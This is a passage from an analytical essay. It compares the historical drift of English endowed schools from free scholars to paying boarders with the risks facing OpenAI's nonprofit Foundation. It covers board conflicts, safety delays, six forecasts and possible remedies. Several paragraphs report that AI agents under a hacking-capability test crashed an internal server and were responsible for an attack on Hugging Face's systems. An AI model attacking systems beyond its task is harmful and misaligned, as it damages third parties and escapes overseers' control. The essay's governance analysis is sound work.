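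The trust has been slow to use even its undisputed powers. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him when loops wrote in October. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. One of the trustees had also left in August to become Anthropic's head of global affairs.

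## What does the schools' history predict for AI labs controlled by nonprofits?

Harrow's governors kept legal control of their school while paying boarders replaced free scholars. They held the land, chose their own successors and appointed the headmasters throughout, and Parliament changed the governing body only afterwards. Keeping control therefore does not by itself preserve a charity's purpose. The people in control also need a reason to defend that purpose and enough information to notice when the charity is drifting from it.

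This matters for OpenAI because its critics' main success was to stop the charity from giving up control of the company. The OpenAI Foundation can choose all of the company's directors, much as Harrow's governors could choose every headmaster. Whether the foundation uses that power to protect its mission depends partly on how many of the causes of the schools' drift are also present at OpenAI.

### The causes of drift, one at a time

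John Lyon let his schoolmaster take paying outsiders as long as the master could still teach everyone well. OpenAI's nonprofit has similarly let a subsidiary earn profits for investors since 2019, at first with a cap on their returns, which OpenAI removed in 2025. This permission is less worrying at OpenAI in one respect. Boarders from other counties were not among the parish boys the school was meant to serve, whereas everyone who pays for ChatGPT is part of the humanity that the charity exists to benefit, so selling them something useful may well be part of the mission. The danger is that selling to customers crowds out the parts of the mission that nobody pays for.

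Those unpaid parts are OpenAI's equivalent of free scholars. Another month of safety testing may benefit the public but, unlike a new customer, it brings in no revenue. OpenAI is also under more pressure than a school with full boarding houses. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow between September and November 2026, and that the latest quarter was running nearly 20 per cent below the company's projections. A business behind its targets will find a month's delay harder to accept.

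Managers' wealth depends on the business at least as closely as a Victorian schoolmaster's income did. A master at Uppingham kept each year's profit on his boarders. OpenAI's employees own shares, whose price reflects the profits investors expect many years from now, so one decision can change an employee's wealth by more than a year's pay. Managers can also gain through other companies. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman's stake in Helion Energy, a fusion company in talks to sell power to OpenAI, is worth about $1.7 billion.

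The board's closeness to the business is a stronger cause of mission drift at OpenAI than it was at most schools. School governors moved in the same circles as the boarders' parents, but few had any share in the boarding profits. At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found that the two who joined in July 2026 run firms that are big enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

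A charity's purpose can also be reinterpreted as the institution's own success. This happened at Harrow in 1810, when a judge decided that Lyon's charity existed to maintain the school. No court has done this to OpenAI, whose legal purpose is still to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but the reinterpretation has begun in the way OpenAI talks. Not For Private Gain found that the company sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, and the chair, Bret Taylor, defends the structure by arguing that the company's success makes the charity richer. A director who accepts both ideas can treat almost any commercial success as a service to humanity.

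Enforcement is better than it was at Harrow. Two elected attorneys general can act, and a Foundation director could probably sue in California as well. But the attorneys general have many other duties and depend on OpenAI for much of what they know. California's current lawsuit will not test whether the Foundation has kept to its purpose.

At Harrow, legal approval came long after the change, and some of it was only acquiescence. Lyon's statutes gave the governors several duties besides the school, such as paying for a preacher. Rajah records that they still honoured some of these duties in 1895 but no longer do, and that in 2024 both sides asked him to assume, without deciding, that the duties had lapsed. OpenAI's case partly fits this pattern of later legal approval. The attorneys general intervened before the restructuring closed and obtained concessions, but they still accepted a profit-making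 business that was already six years old and the end of the limits on its investors' returns.

Overall, the pressures on OpenAI are at least as strong as those on the schools, and the legal defences are better.

### How the differences change the prediction

Investors make drift more likely. Nobody could buy shares in Harrow, and the closest equivalent was a master who ran a boarding house for profit. OpenAI could fail to raise $20 billion if it displeased investors, a much larger loss than the fees a headmaster lost when he displeased a boy's parents. A stock market listing would offer some protection, because OpenAI would have to publish accounts and disclose conflicts of interest, which few school governors did. But it would also add shareholders who want a return.

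The Foundation's endowment makes it less likely than a school to neglect its giving, but more likely to hesitate before using its control. School endowments became small compared with fees, so governors could truthfully say that they could not afford more free places. The Foundation cannot say the same of its grants, and it has no need to cut them to keep the company running. But its wealth gives it less independence than a school's land did. Lyon's governors received the same rent even if they turned a boarder away. At the end of 2025, a 1 per cent fall in the value of the Foundation's shares in the company would have cost it $1.4 billion, more than the $1 billion it planned to commit to grants over the following year.

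Humanity cannot sue, which makes drift harder to stop. The people of Harrow could name the boys who had stopped attending, and they took their complaint to court, although they lost. No one can list the people whom OpenAI has failed to benefit. But some of those it harms can act on their own behalf. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

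OpenAI is changing quickly, which makes drift easier to notice but harder to repair. The people who made its original promises are still alive, and some of them testified about those promises this year, whereas parishioners in 1806 could not question John Lyon. In May 2025, public pressure led OpenAI to reverse a plan it had announced five months earlier. Many of the schools that drifted became free again in 1944, after charging fees for generations, but there may not be that much time to reform OpenAI. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman predicted that OpenAI would have what he considers AGI running internally before 2027. If he is even roughly right, a reform that takes twenty years will come too late to affect the most important decisions.

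The schools also had nothing like the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified during the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had held up others by requesting more data, all without pushback. This is the best evidence that the Foundation will not simply repeat Harrow's history. However, OpenAI has not explained when these delays happened or what it lost by them, and delays that managers readily accept test the committee's power less than a refusal they opposed would.

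In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI looked more like a school whose governors left everything to the headmaster. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious activity to a test of its models' hacking skills, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed testing. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. A committee that approves releases may hear too late about decisions made during testing, just as governors who met once in five years heard too late about admissions.

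### Can one history support a forecast?

One clear case of drift, such as the schools, is enough to disprove the claim that legal control guarantees an organisation will keep its purpose. The schools' history cannot show that drift is likely, or predict what an AI company will do, since it is a single analogy, chosen because the schools drifted.

The schools also provide a little evidence about how likely drift is, because there were hundreds of them and they did not all behave alike. Schools with a funder who paid for free places usually kept those places, and most of the schools that had to choose in 1975 between fees and the state system chose fees. But they all operated under one country's law and class system, so they provide much less evidence than several hundred unrelated cases would. Studies of other charities also suggest weaker drift. Microfinance lenders showed no general move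 towards richer customers, and Danish foundations have controlled successful companies for decades. These are good reasons to avoid very confident predictions of drift.

Lévesque (2026) offers a rival explanation that does not involve schools. *Public Good or Private Gain?* compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary company, and concludes that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, largely because AI costs so much to build. Kolter's testimony suggests that this is not true of all three. Still, if an ordinary company facing the same costs would behave the same way, a lab's behaviour reveals little about nonprofit control. The most useful predictions are therefore about things that only a charity can do or fail to do.

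### Six predictions

All the predictions in the table assume that OpenAI remains an independent company. Each percentage is a judgement of how likely a prediction is to come true if its condition is met. If the condition is not met, the prediction is void.

| Condition and prediction | Period | Confidence | Sign to look for | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If OpenAI lists its shares, the Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint directors | To the end of 2028 | 90% | The company's certificate of incorporation after the listing | Other shareholders gain a vote in appointing directors |
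| If most Foundation directors still sit on the company's board, the Foundation does not overrule managers at serious commercial cost | To the end of 2028 | 75% | No public record of it removing a director over the mission or cancelling a release that managers wanted | One documented case of either |
| If the Foundation commits at least $1 billion a year, OpenAI offers grants as the main proof that it serves its mission | Annual reports published in 2027 and 2028 | 70% | Detailed lists of grants, with no count of the models that the safety committee delayed or changed | A report that gives the count and the reasons |
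| If the charity rewrites the mission in its tax return, the new wording is at least as broad as now | Returns for 2026 to 2029 | 75% | No return of "safely" or of the phrase about financial return | Either phrase comes back, or the charity adds a narrower duty |
| If the Foundation keeps meeting the countable terms of 2025, neither attorney general sues to enforce its charitable purpose or those terms | To the end of 2028 | 75% | Court filings in California and Delaware | Such a lawsuit, or a settlement that makes most Foundation directors leave the company's board |
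| If OpenAI's revenue stays below its targets through 2027, it weakens a safety promise that no law requires | To the end of 2028 | 60% | A new safety framework without the promise to stop developing models with critical capabilities | OpenAI keeps the promise in writing and visibly acts on it |

The Foundation's power to appoint directors will probably survive a listing because only the Foundation can give it up, and its directors have a strong reason to keep a share that protects their own positions. It is uncertain whether OpenAI will list. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made no final decision on timing when it filed its first papers.

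The prediction about overruling managers most directly expresses the main lesson of the schools' history. Delays don't count, because the committee has already obtained two. This prediction is also the hardest to check, because the Foundation might cancel a product in private. Lawsuits have been a good source of such information so far, and the California case could reveal more. If the Foundation keeps its control and uses it against the company's commercial interests, then Harrow's history was a poor predictor of the Foundation's behavior.

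OpenAI already tends to describe the OpenAI Foundation as a grantmaker. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation's website lists three programmes for advancing its mission, all of which make grants. The Foundation was also a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seem to have supported RAISE US from their businesses, so OpenAI's charity may be paying for something its company would otherwise have funded.

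Schools usually changed their formal wording last, but OpenAI's charity has changed the mission in its tax returns often, with Fortune (2026) counting six changes in nine returns. That wording is easier to change than the company's legal mission, which can't be changed without notifying California's Attorney General. It also matters less, so a broader mission statement in a tax return would be only mild evidence of drift.

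Regulators tend to accept minimum compliance because it is easy to verify. In its September review, Not For Private Gain marked OpenAI as compliant on matters that anyone can check, such as where its headquarters are and whether it still publishes its Charter. The group could only call OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on whether directors consider nothing but the mission in safety decisions. An attorney general who went to court over that would have to prove what directors were thinking. The confidence figure is no higher than 75 per cent because Bonta is already investigating OpenAI and has shown he is willing to sue it.

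The prediction about safety promises compares them to free places, which schools were most likely to cut when no one could insist on them. In its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities until suitable safeguards exist. In May 2026, it published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI can be penalised for breaking this second framework, but the promise to stop is not in it. In August, OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, slowed its training and said it would update the voluntary policy. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and had still not published the update in September. The slowdown was a real concession, so confidence in the prediction is only 60 per cent. An ordinary company short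 of money might also drop such a promise, so the prediction tests resource dependence better than nonprofit control.

Comparing the Foundation with Anthropic's trustees, who own no shares in the company, would also test whether the Foundation's wealth makes it reluctant to act. If it does, the trustees should oppose Anthropic's managers more often than the Foundation opposes OpenAI's. If both bodies are equally passive, a better explanation may be that trustees everywhere lack staff and defer to the people who know the technology.

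### Remedies that worked for schools

Outside money did the most to bring back free places at the schools. Such funding would be very difficult to repeat at OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in a single round this year. Only a large government could replace its investors, and OpenAI would then depend on that government. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the US government a 5 per cent stake. That stake would gain value when the companies earned more, whereas the grants paid schools to do something unprofitable.

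A smaller version is more realistic. Doncaster's town corporation paid for ten free places without taking over the grammar school. A government or a group of donors could likewise pay for specific work that customers will not fund, such as testing by outside researchers. This would help with costs that someone can price, but it would not compensate OpenAI for holding back a model worth billions.

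Courts can also take away the rewards of drift, as the judge in the Portsmouth case did when he disallowed the masters' higher salaries. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from what he considers its risky practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That objection is reasonable on grounds of both fairness and effectiveness, since a penalty on one company may just send its customers to a less careful rival.

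Measurable duties worked well when they came with money, as under the grant rules of 1907, because an official could count the free places. The Foundation's duty to humanity can't be measured this way. A regulator could add duties that can, such as a minimum payout each year, a minimum period of outside testing before a release, or a share of computing power reserved for independent safety researchers. Each should name who benefits. But people learn to meet a target without serving its purpose, as prosperous families did when they moved to Harrow to claim free places.

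More independent governors would help too, but only if they have staff. Schools on the lower grant disliked the rules about outside governors more than they disliked free places, which suggests that the rules had some effect. But many Victorian governors had no financial interest in their schools and still did nothing. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that an advisory commission set up by OpenAI recommended a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial aims. The commission's advice was not binding, and it disbanded after reporting. The simplest step would be to fill most of the Foundation's board seats with people who do not sit on the company's board. They would know less about the company than the present directors, so they would need their own lawyers and technical experts. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had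 a chief executive or any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

The Schools Inquiry Commission also wanted permanent outside inspection, but the government left it out of the 1869 Act. OpenAI has begun something similar. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The assessors have access to a secure site and can talk to employees, which is more access than most school inspectors had. The arrangements also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules for publishing the results.

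But OpenAI started the pilot voluntarily, and it covers the safety of models rather than the charity's conduct. In 1865 an inspector could report that a school had one pupil and two well-paid masters, and both masters could still keep their posts for life. The assessors need someone with the power to act on their findings, and the Foundation's safety committee already has that power. A permanent scheme could require the assessors to report to the committee and to both attorneys general, and require the committee to publish its response.
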